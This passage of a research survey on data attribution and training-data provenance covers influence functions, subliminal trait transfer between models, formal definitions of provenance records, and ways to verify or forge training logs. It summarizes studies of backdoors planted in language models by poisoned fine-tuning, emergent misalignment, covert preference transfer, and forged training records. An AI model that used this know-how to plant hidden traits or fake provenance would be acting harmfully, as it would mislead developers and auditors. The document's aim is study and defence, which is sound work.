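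K-FAC was the most consistent approximation, TrackStar was best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", where matching the word is enough. It did about as well as the best influence method on word order in questions, and worse on everything else.

For Wikipedia facts, only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a normalization step, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

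A sentence from outside the removed data could be ranked highly by mistake, or because it helped the model despite lacking the property. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". This experiment can't separate the two cases, because it removed sentences by property, not rank. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Dai and others on 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing the most influential sentences outside the filters lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. So at least some indirect evidence does help the model. How far this applies to larger models is unclear, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed.

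### Known origins and known answers

The 5,000 artificial tasks that Bouadi and colleagues used are useful here because each has a complete origin record. Influence scores identified tasks that affected accuracy, but they were only weakly related to the origin records. A randomly chosen task whose recipe matched the behavior under study scored higher than a randomly chosen non-matching task only 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the recipe.

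For one behavior, reliance on misleading shortcuts, the better method depends on whether one checks origins or removal effects:

| Measure | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to all tasks | 1.60 times | 1.81 times |
| Extra damage from removing top-ranked shortcut tasks instead of random ones | 0.030 | 0.023 |

A method can be sound even if its results are only weakly related to the records. Two tasks with the same recipe can have very different effects on the model, so even a perfect ranking of tasks by effect would not group them by recipe.

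In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test in which the documents supporting a language model's answers are known. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and concepts. They further trained nine open models on these articles and several variants of each, then asked the models short questions about them. Some variants were paraphrases. Others, called anti-documents, kept the name, topic and much of the wording but deleted or altered the facts needed for the answers. A search method based only on resemblance will rank anti-documents highly, but the test counts them as wrong.

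On average, the best of eleven text-search methods put a supporting document in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained for this task, mainly on text features and the language models' internal states, reached 52.2%. Both did much better on plainly worded questions (55.7% and 77.2%) than on indirect ones (12.0% and 17.7%).

Li and colleagues never retrained a model without an article, so these figures measure only support. Removing the original article might not have changed an answer, since the paraphrases would have remained. An anti-document might have helped a model learn a person's name or field, but it would still count as a wrong result. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim".

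### Subliminal learning

In most of these experiments, the influential data had a visible connection to the behavior, even if only a shared name. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, may involve no visible connection.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may now answer "cat". Searching its new training data for cats would find nothing, even though the student picked up the preference from that data.

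A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, summarized in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough gradient step on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two parameters, u and v, that start at 0. Each model's answer to a number task is u + v, and its preference for cats is u. Making the teacher prefer cats raises its u to 1, which also raises its number answer to 1. Training the student to give that answer by gradient descent raises its u and v equally, to 0.5 each, so its preference for cats also rises to 0.5. If the student's number answer were instead v + w, where w is a third parameter, the same training would leave u at 0 and the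 preference would not transfer. In the first case, an influence score could in principle detect the transfer, because a training step on the number task raises u, but someone reading the number task could not.

The effect can be fragile in real models. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains only small matrices added to it. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. The original rate was 9%.

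Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer after training all the parameters, in a much smaller model. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from models without the preference, and counted how many of the other students ended up with a stronger preference than every control:

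| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Their median gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is not necessary for transfer, but it makes a large difference. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at language in general.

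The numbers contain some trace of the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. These preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Someone who compared the frequencies with those from an ordinary model might notice a difference, but couldn't tell from them that it had anything to do with animals.

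A record of each example's origin might not explain the behavior either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and others that selects examples from an existing dataset by how well they agree with a teacher model that has a particular trait. The examples' origins have nothing to do with the trait, which a model trained on them acquires because of how they were selected.

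Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the parameters instead of the data. One teacher generates datasets for several unrelated tasks, and they train the same base model separately on each one. The tasks change the parameters in different ways, but the trait should change them in much the same way every time. Their method estimates the direction of this shared change. When they exaggerated the change along that direction, the model brought up the teacher's favorite animal in reply to unrelated prompts. An investigator could therefore discover the trait without guessing it first. But the method requires several datasets from one teacher, produces a direction even if there is no trait, and does not identify which examples transmitted the trait.

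### When a supporting document is enough

People who ask for a source often just want support for a claim. Someone checking when a bridge opened needs a reliable document with the date, whether or not the model trained on it. Worledge and colleagues make the same point about legal documents written by a model. A lawyer has to confirm that the document follows local law, but can use texts that weren't in the training data. Worledge and colleagues also allow for preferring some sources over others, which is essential in the bridge example because forty websites support the wrong date.

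*Tracing the Data Trail* distinguishes systems that retrieve documents before answering from those that search for a source afterward. If a system retrieves first, the document is at least part of the model's input. A search afterward may find no source, for example because the model learned the fact from a private one.

Support is also a reasonable basis for some kinds of credit. Scholars cite the paper that established a finding, not the books that taught them to read. Credit based on removal effects would give each of the forty websites nothing, while a citation could name the best of them or the guidebook. But if payments were based on support, money could go to a page that the developer never used, and none would go to writers who shaped the model's style. Worledge and colleagues treat paying writers for training data as a contributive problem. They suggest that evidence of a model memorizing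 a text should include both an exact match and a large influence.

Someone who wants to change a model's behavior needs more than a document that supports its output. A company could search its training data for a person's false birthday and delete every page it found, but the model might still give the same date. In the Wikipedia experiment, about 60% of the learned facts remained after that kind of deletion. Many behaviors also aren't claims, so there is no statement for a document to support. When OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, the company found that a reward signal was the cause.

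## What a definition of behavioral provenance must specify, and why trained models resist it

To change a model's behavior, one has to know which training units the behavior depends on, and researchers have no agreed definition of a correct answer. One can try to build a definition from dependency-correctness, which rejects any record that omits an input able to change the output. Taken literally, this would put almost everything in the record, because nearly every training unit shifts the parameters a little. The natural repair is to add a tolerance:

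A set P of training units is a correct record of a behavior, with tolerance ε, if no permitted change to the units outside P moves the expected behavior by more than ε.

This construction is a proposal that still needs testing. For example, it doesn't yet specify which changes are permitted, and the answer can depend heavily on that.

In the parcel model, the predicted price of a 2 kg parcel is €5. Deleting only A changes the prediction by €0.20, deleting only B changes it by €2.00, and deleting only C changes it by €1.00. If the definition allows only single deletions and sets a tolerance of €0.25, {B, C} is a correct record. With a tolerance of €1, {B} is enough. A record that lists all three examples is always correct, so only small records are informative.

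### The behavior and the unit

The definition must specify a number to measure, but many behaviors that worry developers are traits that appear in many different outputs. One is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. If an investigator picks one bad answer and computes how much each training example influenced it, the results may reflect that answer's wording more than the trait.

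Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to attribute the trait itself. They represent it as a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally at some layer. If a(x) stands for the activations on a prompt x, the behavior is

f(x) = v · a(x),

and they put the gradient of this f into the usual influence formula.

In one case, a model that Kowal and colleagues had fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. When they grouped the influential training data by topic, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highly. Concept Influence instead ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highly, and nearly all of that influence came from the misaligned part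 of the data.

They also removed the top-ranked examples from four fine-tuning datasets, retrained the models, and had a language model judge how "evil" they were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

A direction is still not quite suitable for the definition because it is specific to one model's internals. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned from a shared base model, so the direction probably kept its meaning, but in a model trained from new random parameters, the same direction could have an unrelated meaning. The judge's score is a better choice for f because it applies to any model, and the direction can be used to search for candidates.

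Even a score has to be an average over some set of prompts, and the choice of prompts can matter a great deal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared the influence scores of differently labeled examples and found that the gap between them ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers sampled.

The part of an answer being measured also matters. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. They then tried four attribution methods to find the wrong answers. Detection scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.64 and 0.94 when f measured the answer token, but between 0.11 and 0.13 when f was the loss on the explanation.

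The units a definition allows also limit what a provenance record can include. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward signal rather than a document. If the definition had allowed only documents, a record could have satisfied it and still left out the cause.

### The permitted changes

Suppose anyone may replace a training example with anything. In the parcel model, raising the recorded price of A by €1 raises the prediction by €0.33, so a large enough change to A can shift the prediction beyond any tolerance. The same is true of B and C, so the only correct record is the full one. Now suppose one may only correct each price by up to €0.30. The prediction can then shift by at most €0.10 for A, €0.20 for B and €0.10 for C. These shifts are all within a tolerance of €0.25, so the empty record is correct for single corrections.

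The record can also depend on whether the permitted change is deleting pages or correcting them. In the example of the forty web pages with the wrong date for the bridge, suppose the model gives whichever date more pages state. If any number of pages can be deleted, a record needs only one page, because that page keeps the answer at "1932" even if all the others are deleted. If pages can instead be corrected to "1923", a record needs 21 pages, so that they still outnumber the other nineteen if all of those are corrected.

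This problem also occurs in real models. Li and colleagues computed the exact effects of removing and of upweighting individual training examples in a simple image classifier. The two effects ranked the examples differently, and estimation error was not the cause. This makes it less surprising that Luo and colleagues got such different results from deleting examples and from rewriting them.

A definition must also specify whether to replace the removed data. Removing one page in a million barely changes the amount of training. But if a source makes up a fifth of the data, removing it without a replacement also cuts training by a fifth, which may make the model worse at everything. Replacing it with other text keeps the amount of training fixed, but then the experiment measures the difference between the effects of the source and those of its replacement.

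Deng and colleagues tested a much narrower change, leaving an example out of a single update. If a run goes through its data ten times, this removes one of the example's ten appearances, whereas deleting it from the dataset would remove all ten.

### A distribution over runs

Because the random seed affects the trained model, the definition refers to expected behavior, averaged over seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how the whole distribution over training runs changes, not only its average. They define an example's distributional influence as a difference between the distributions with and without that example. This can be a difference in mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to produce the other.

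An average over training runs can hide a page's effect. Suppose that with the page in the data, every run produces a model that outputs "1932" half the time. Without the page, half the runs produce a model that always outputs it, and the other half produce one that never does. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the record may omit the page. But the Wasserstein distance is 0.5, because every model's probability of outputting "1932" has moved by that much.

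Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar split in a small regression task. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) describes a case in which the right ranking of training examples depends on the developer's plans. Deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Deleting another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain once should probably delete the first. A developer who will train twenty models and keep the best should delete the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one run will show the 1-point gain.

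Fixing the seed lets someone who cares about one deployed model ignore other runs, but small disturbances can still grow during training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter language models with different seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Deleting a page can change the order of everything after it, so with a fixed seed and a tolerance well below 0.007, a correct record might have to include almost every page. MAGIC's accurate predictions for single runs depend on making training smooth enough to avoid this sensitivity.

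Averaging over seeds removes the problem in principle, but it takes an enormous number of runs. The seed noise that Vary and colleagues measured gives an estimate for CIFAR-10. If the effects of the 50,000 images add up and the positive ones balance the negative ones, a typical image's effect is about 0.5% of the standard deviation between seeds. Measuring it with a standard error of half its size would take roughly 340,000 runs with the image and as many without.

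This is why Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. A method could predict the distribution well and still seem to fail when someone checks its predictions against a few retrained models.

Collecting more outputs from one model doesn't replace training more models. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared 25 training runs of one image generator, with ten sets of samples from each. Retraining moved a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples did.

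### One change or many

Suppose a behavior comes entirely from 1,000 training units that each add 0.001 to it, and the tolerance is 0.01. Deleting any one unit changes the behavior by 0.001, which is within the tolerance, so the empty record is correct for single deletions even though it lists none of the behavior's sources.

If any number of units can be missing at once, a correct record can leave out at most ten and must hold at least 990, since deleting eleven would move the behavior by 0.011.

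The empty record is still correct with a limit of ten deletions at a time, but when the limit rises to eleven, the smallest correct record jumps from zero to 990 units. Any 990 units make a correct record, so there are about 2.6 × 10²³ equally small records, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

Exact dependency-correctness has no such gap between single and joint changes. Under the definition by Cheney and colleagues, changing an input whose label is missing from an output changes neither the output nor its labels. One can therefore change all such inputs, one after another, without changing the output. With a tolerance of ε, each step can change the behavior by up to ε, and these changes can add up.

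The definition for joint deletions is connected to the older notion of a witness. For a positive query with a yes-or-no result and a tolerance below 1, the smallest correct records are the smallest witnesses. For Paris, these are the three pairs of employees. Under the definition for single deletions, the record for Paris is empty.

As with the employees, any one of the forty web pages is a correct record for the answer "1932", no matter how many of the others we delete. But if the behavior is the log-odds of "1932" and each page adds a little to it, a record with a small tolerance must include nearly all forty. So the choice between an answer and its log-odds, which also comes up in fitting datamodels, can determine whether the record contains one page or nearly all of them.

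Ranking units by individual effect is not a reliable way to find the smallest record either. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that picking the top-scoring examples ignores interactions between them. Each of the forty pages has a removal effect of zero, so a ranking would give no reason to include any of them.

### Stability and differential privacy

Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers want each unit of training data to have a small effect. A training procedure is uniformly stable with bound β if changing one unit, in any dataset, changes the loss on any test example by at most β. Theorists use such bounds to show that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data.

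If the behavior is a loss and β is no larger than ε, the empty record is correct for every change to a single unit. Changing k units together can move the loss by up to kβ, so for joint changes the guarantee allows a record to omit ε/β units. With β = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is ten units, as in the example with 1,000.

We can learn little from stability about how much the data matter as a whole. A set of n numbers between 0 and 1 completely determines its average, but changing one of them moves the average by at most 1/n, which is tiny if n is a billion.

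Differential privacy bounds probabilities instead. In its simplest form, adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^γ, where the developer chooses γ. Suppose γ is 0.1 for each web page, and the probability of getting a model that outputs "1932" would be 1% without any of the forty pages. One page can raise this to at most 1.1%. Forty pages can raise it by a factor of e⁴, to about 55%.

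A developer with such a guarantee could truthfully tell each of the forty site owners that their page had almost no effect. The guarantee is meant to limit each page's effect, so it also leaves little provenance to report for any single page. Someone who wants the date corrected would still have to look for the pages as a group.

The guarantees of differential privacy cover the worst case over all datasets. Panda and colleagues use the same mathematics to measure influence in one actual dataset. If a coin toss decided whether a set of examples was in the training data, someone could try to guess the result from the trained model's behavior. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influential the examples were.

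They express this as a number μ, the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves. If the effect of a single training step is μ, the effect of k such steps is at most μ√k. At 0.005 per step, 10,000 steps give at most 0.5, so the best guesser would be right at most 60% of the time. For the typical CIFAR-10 image, μ would be about 0.005 for the whole run, and the best guesser would be right 50.1% of the time.

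They justify using a single number by arguing that the combined effect of many small steps approaches a bell curve. That seems reasonable for someone who observes every step, but it is less convincing for the finished model's answer to one question, which may be "1932" or "1923". Describing the certain gain of 0.1 points and the occasional gain of 1 point would still take more than one number.

### Removals that create a behavior

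For a positive query, one can test a record for joint deletions by deleting everything outside it. If the result survives, it also survives deleting any part of that data. This test is unreliable for a query that returns cities with exactly one employee. If New York's only employees are John and Paul, deleting both leaves New York out of the output, but deleting only John puts it in. An empty record for New York's absence would pass the test, which deletes everyone, but would miss the effect of deleting John alone.

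Training has the same difficulty, so testing a record that omits ten units means trying all 1,024 subsets of those units, with enough random seeds for each to average out the noise.

Kowal and colleagues strengthened a trait by removing training data. Half the examples in their insecure-code dataset were benign, and a model fine-tuned on the full dataset scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil". When they kept only the 10–20% of examples ranked most misaligned, the score was about ten times as high. The smaller runs had no new bad examples and fewer training steps, so the deleted examples had probably been suppressing the trait.

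The absence of a behavior therefore has provenance too. If a model does not give dangerous advice, the provenance record for that absence has to include the training examples that prevent such advice, even if none of them resemble it.

A definition that accounts for absent data would also need a fixed list of the texts that someone might add, because a developer could add new pages that change almost any behavior. If the definition permits arbitrary additions, even a record of the entire training set is incorrect. Grädel and Tannen's tokens for absent facts require a similar list of the facts that might have been present.

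### Several stages of training

When one query runs on the results of another, their provenance is easy to combine. The later query's polynomials contain tokens for the earlier query's results, and we can replace each token with the polynomial that the earlier query produced for that result. We would like to combine a record for fine-tuning with a record for pretraining in the same way.

A pretraining record made for one behavior may omit data that matters after fine-tuning. Suppose a base model has two parameters, a and b, and its behavior is a. One pretraining page affects only b, raising it from 0 to 1, so a record for the base model's behavior doesn't need to include that page. If fine-tuning then adds b to a, the final behavior depends on the page. To be safe, the pretraining record would have to cover every feature of the base model that later stages might use.

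Tolerances also grow from one training stage to the next. If fine-tuning can triple the difference between two base models, a pretraining tolerance of 0.01 guarantees only a tolerance of 0.03 after fine-tuning, plus the tolerance for the fine-tuning data.

The size of this factor can depend on the earlier stage. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning on noisy labels and reinforcement learning. Better pretraining made the model less sensitive to label noise, and longer fine-tuning improved its eventual performance after reinforcement learning. The effect of a fine-tuning example therefore depends on the other stages, and one can't treat it as a fixed amount to add to their effects.

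In reinforcement learning, the model also produces much of its own training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that pretrains the model on stored text. In the later stages, the model writes the text itself and receives feedback from a reward or a teacher model. If an early training example had been missing, the model would have written different training text afterwards.

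Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to define the effect of a change in training data on the final model. Replay keeps all later data the same, while recollection lets the altered model generate new data from that point on. Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs.

Rege's proof uses a learner that chooses between two options in each of two rounds and sees the reward for the option it chose. A reward of 1 for option 1 raises the log-odds of choosing option 1 by the step size divided by that option's current probability. A reward of 1 for option 2 lowers those log-odds by the step size divided by option 2's current probability.

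The signs can differ under this rule. For example, suppose the step size is 2 and both options always give a reward of 1. Suppose also that the log-odds before the second round are 0.1, and would have been 0 without a certain experience in the first round.

| Second round | Final log-odds without the experience | Final log-odds with it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, replayed | 4.00 | 3.91 | −0.09 |
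| Option 2, replayed | −4.00 | −4.11 | −0.11 |
| Learner chooses anew (average) | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

In replay, the experience lowers the final log-odds whichever choice is in the log. But the experience also made the learner more likely to choose option 1 in the second round, and the average effect is positive when this change is included. With a learning rate of 0.2, replay gives about +0.08 and recollection +0.10. Rege proves that this gap shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls, if no option's probability gets close to 0 or 1.

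In general, no amount of replaying can determine the result of recollection. Rege constructs learning environments where each possible replay gives the same result in every environment, but recollection does not. The replays show what the altered model would learn from any given data, but not which data it would encounter.

The exception is when the model affects its future data only through choices whose probabilities are known. One can then reweight the logged data by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to produce it. Reinforcement learning with fixed prompts and a fixed grader seems to fit. But the weights multiply across choices. If each of 10,000 tokens became 0.1% more likely, the weight would be about 22,000, and a few logged runs could dominate the estimate.

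In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, so some of the student's behavior traces back to the teacher's training data. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), the open model Skywork-OR1 32B started from a base model, was trained on outputs of the reasoning model R1, and then went through reinforcement learning. A record tracing its behavior to original documents would have to include R1's training data, and testing that record would require retraining R1.

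One can choose a larger unit instead, as experiments on subliminal learning do. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares a student model trained on text from a teacher instructed to love owls with a control student. The comparison tests whether the instruction mattered, but it treats all the teacher's text as a single unit, so it cannot identify which sequences transmitted the preference.

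### The full definition

With these choices made explicit, the definition becomes longer. Let D be the training data and other inputs for all the stages, divided into units. Let f be a behavior measured on a stated set of prompts, and let M(D) be the distribution of f over training runs. Let C be a list of permitted changes, k the largest number of units that may change at once, and Δ a measure of the difference between distributions. A set P is a correct record if

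Δ(M(D), M(D′)) ≤ ε

for every D′ that one can reach from D by a change in C to at most k units, all outside P. The description of M must also say whether later stages generate new data and whether the total amount of training stays fixed.

For the forty pages, a developer might choose the probability of "1932" as f, deletion as the only permitted change, 40 as k, and a tolerance of 0.1. A claim that the model learned the date from these pages "because they are influential" leaves most of these choices unspecified, so two careful researchers could disagree about it without either having made a mistake.

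### Whether group averages are enough

One might object that few people need a record of individual pages. A developer usually decides whether to keep a whole source, and could measure the average behavior of models trained with and without it. *GUDA* (2026) defines attribution for image generators this way. It divides the training set into groups, such as artistic styles, and compares the full model with one trained without a given group.

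Sorting the 1,000 units into 20 groups of 50 helps, because each group moves the behavior by 0.05, well above the tolerance of 0.01. Every group then belongs in the record, even if the record only covers deleting one group at a time. Grouping also makes noise less of a problem. If 50 CIFAR-10 images all push a prediction the same way, detecting their joint effect takes 1/2,500 as many runs as detecting the effect of one image, or about 140 runs with the group and 140 without it.

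Experiments also support attributing a behavior to a group of training examples when the behavior comes from a distinct set of them. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model by fine-tuning it on examples in which a trigger led to a wrong answer. The backdoor worked 81% of the time. They used TracIn, with the answer token as the behavior, to select the top 10% of the training data for removal. About 84% of the selected examples were poisoned. Retraining without the selected data reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

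But the result for a group depends on how the data is divided into groups. If half the forty pages are in a group of travel sites and half are in a group of history sites, removing either group leaves the wrong date in place. A group can also contain 25 units that raise a behavior and 25 that lower it, and show no average effect, even though deleting only the units that lower it would cause a large change.

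The objection holds for a developer whose data falls into natural groups and who will only ever keep or drop whole groups. It doesn't help the owner of one page who wants to be paid, or a person who wants to know which page a false birthday came from. Dividing a group's effect by its number of pages credits every page equally, including those that had no effect.

### Queries with totals are dense too

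Another objection is that the same problem arises in databases. Cheney and colleagues' main example is a query that computes averages, and an average depends on every number in it. On this view, a trained model differs from an average only in scale.

The objection is right about the size of the record. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half earning €30,000 and half earning €70,000, and a query returns the average of €50,000. Deleting any one employee moves the average by about €20, so with a tolerance of €100, an empty record is correct for single deletions. For joint deletions, a correct record can omit at most four employees from each pay group, because deleting five from the same group would move the average by more than €100. The record must therefore include at least 992 of the 1,000 employees. It is as dense as the record in the example with 1,000 training units, even though an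 average is one of the simplest queries.

But the database can also compute the effect of any set of deletions almost immediately. It keeps the total and the number of employees, subtracts the deleted employees' contribution from each, and divides. The dense record is harmless because nobody has to rely on it. As with the parcel model, how-provenance provides a short expression that gives the answer for every subset.

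A deep network's behavior depends on many training examples, and no short expression gives the effect of removing them. Each nonlinear training step depends on the accumulated result of all earlier steps, so the effect of deleting one example can depend on which others are deleted. Queries and trained models therefore differ partly in degree, in how many inputs matter, and partly in kind, in whether anyone can work out the effect of removing inputs without repeating the computation.

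## Recording the run and building models whose sources can be separated

Under the definition of a correct record, provenance depends on the training data and the training procedure. It cannot always be worked out from the finished parameters, because two different datasets can produce exactly the same model.

### The same weights from different data

The parcel model trains on A (1 kg, €2), B (2 kg, €4) and C (1 kg, €5). Suppose two other 1 kg parcels, costing €3 and €4, replace A and C. Gradient descent on this model uses only the sum of weight times price and the sum of squared weights, and both sums stay the same. The slope again moves from 0 to 1.5, 2.1 and 2.34 and settles at 2.5, so no one can tell from the final model or any step along the way which parcels it trained on.

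The two models have different provenance, though. With the original data, removing the most expensive 1 kg parcel lowers the predicted price of a 2 kg parcel by €1.00. With the altered data, it lowers the price by €0.60. No method could work out both numbers from the parameters, because the parameters are identical.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it is as if certain data had never been in its training set. Many methods count as successful if they bring the model's parameters close to those that training without the data would have produced. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that if training without the data could have produced the original parameters, a developer can leave the model unchanged and claim success. They conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure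 that produced the model, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure. The same applies to provenance, because the claim that a model never trained on a particular page is a claim about its training run.

Their main theorem covers training that averages gradients over batches of b examples, all drawn independently from one distribution. As b grows, every batch's average gradient approaches the average for the whole distribution, so the batches become interchangeable. Given two datasets from that distribution, the probability that batches from the second can reproduce every step of every possible run on the first, to within 2ε, is at least

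[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα), where q = σ²/(bε²).

Here σ² is the largest variance of an update from a single example, n is the number of batches in the second dataset, m is the maximum number of steps in a run, and α is the number of possible runs. The bound approaches 1 as b grows. So if a developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited data, almost any dataset is part of a larger one whose runs can be reproduced using a completely separate dataset.

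Those conditions assume a lot. If any of just ten batches can be used at each of ten steps, there are 10¹⁰ possible runs and the exponent is 10¹¹, so q must be around one in a hundred billion for the bound to be useful. The theorem also needs a tolerance above zero. It shows that interchangeable datasets exist, but a developer might not be able to find one for a real model.

### Whether a developer can fake the record

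If the parameters are not enough, a developer could keep a log of the run. In proof-of-learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues, the log contains intermediate checkpoints, the batches used between them and the training settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the logged checkpoint. The two may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because computers round numbers and different hardware may add them in a different order.

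A dishonest developer could try to hide a substitution within that margin. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches containing a particular example with batches that lacked it. The recomputed parameters were within 0.0001 of the logged ones, and within about 0.000001 for large batches. The researchers concluded that such a log cannot prove that an example was absent from training.

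Later researchers dispute how far this holds in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes an objection by Baluta and colleagues, who argue that a verifier should accept no difference at all, because the arithmetic is deterministic. They also prove that existing attacks cannot achieve a difference of zero. Suliman and colleagues consider this standard too strict for a verifier who lacks the original hardware. But even an error of 0.000001 can reveal a substituted batch if honest recomputations vary by much less. Suliman and colleagues measured that variation and found that the errors from substituted batches were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier could easily detect them.

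Suliman and colleagues also looked for exact substitutes, meaning different batches with the same gradient. Infinitely many may exist mathematically, but a valid one must consist of possible data, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

Dixit, Hui and Saab calculate how rare substitutes are in *The Measure of Deception* (2025). Under mild assumptions, the volume of the set of data points whose gradient is within ε of a given gradient shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input features and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. They expect a developer to need very unusual data points, which a verifier could notice. That seems plausible, but a developer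 would search for substitutes deliberately, so rarity alone doesn't rule out finding one.

The parcel model is easy to fool because its gradient is a single number, whereas a language model's gradient has billions of entries that would all have to match. None of these objections applies to exact copies. If two of the forty websites with the wrong bridge date published the same text word for word, swapping one page for the other changes nothing, and no recomputation can show whose page the developer used. A licensing scheme would need a trustworthy origin record to determine that.

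### Proofs of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, try to make a training log hard to fake and checkable with little computation. The developer must derive the random seed from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines both the initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document produces a completely different order, so if a developer swaps a document after training, the checkpoints in the log no longer match the order that the altered dataset requires.

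The verifier can check whether the developer trained on the data in that order because a model temporarily overfits to the data it was just trained on. To do this, it computes how much lower the loss is on a training example than on unseen text. This gap is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the example appears, and then shrinks.

The same gap gives an estimate of how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Suppose 10% of unseen texts, but only 1% of the claimed texts, fall below some threshold for the jump in this gap. Skipped texts should behave like unseen ones, so at most about a tenth of the claimed texts can have been skipped. In experiments with GPT-2, this test could detect even small omissions. Running the new tests on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original training run. The verifier can then retrain the few segments that look suspicious.

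Additions are harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test text that the developer never disclosed. Choi and colleagues retrained segments of about 490 million tokens and could detect additions that made up 5% or 50% of a segment. If the forty bridge pages had 1,000 tokens each, they would make up less than 0.01% of such a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance, and it requires the developer to show the verifier the data and the model.

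Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a scheme in which a fine-tuned model's response comes with a proof linking it to an authorized dataset, without revealing the data or the parameters. The proof links the response only to the dataset as a whole, and a model trained on a dataset can produce responses that don't depend on it.

Proving every step of a large training run still takes too much computation to be practical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Their method instead proves how well a model performs on text that the auditor chose after the developer had committed to the parameters. For the operations it covers, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method needs no access to the training data, so it provides no evidence of provenance.

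A simpler option is a ledger in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such a ledger for training runs and states that it shows only that the record is intact. It would not reveal false information that the developer originally entered.

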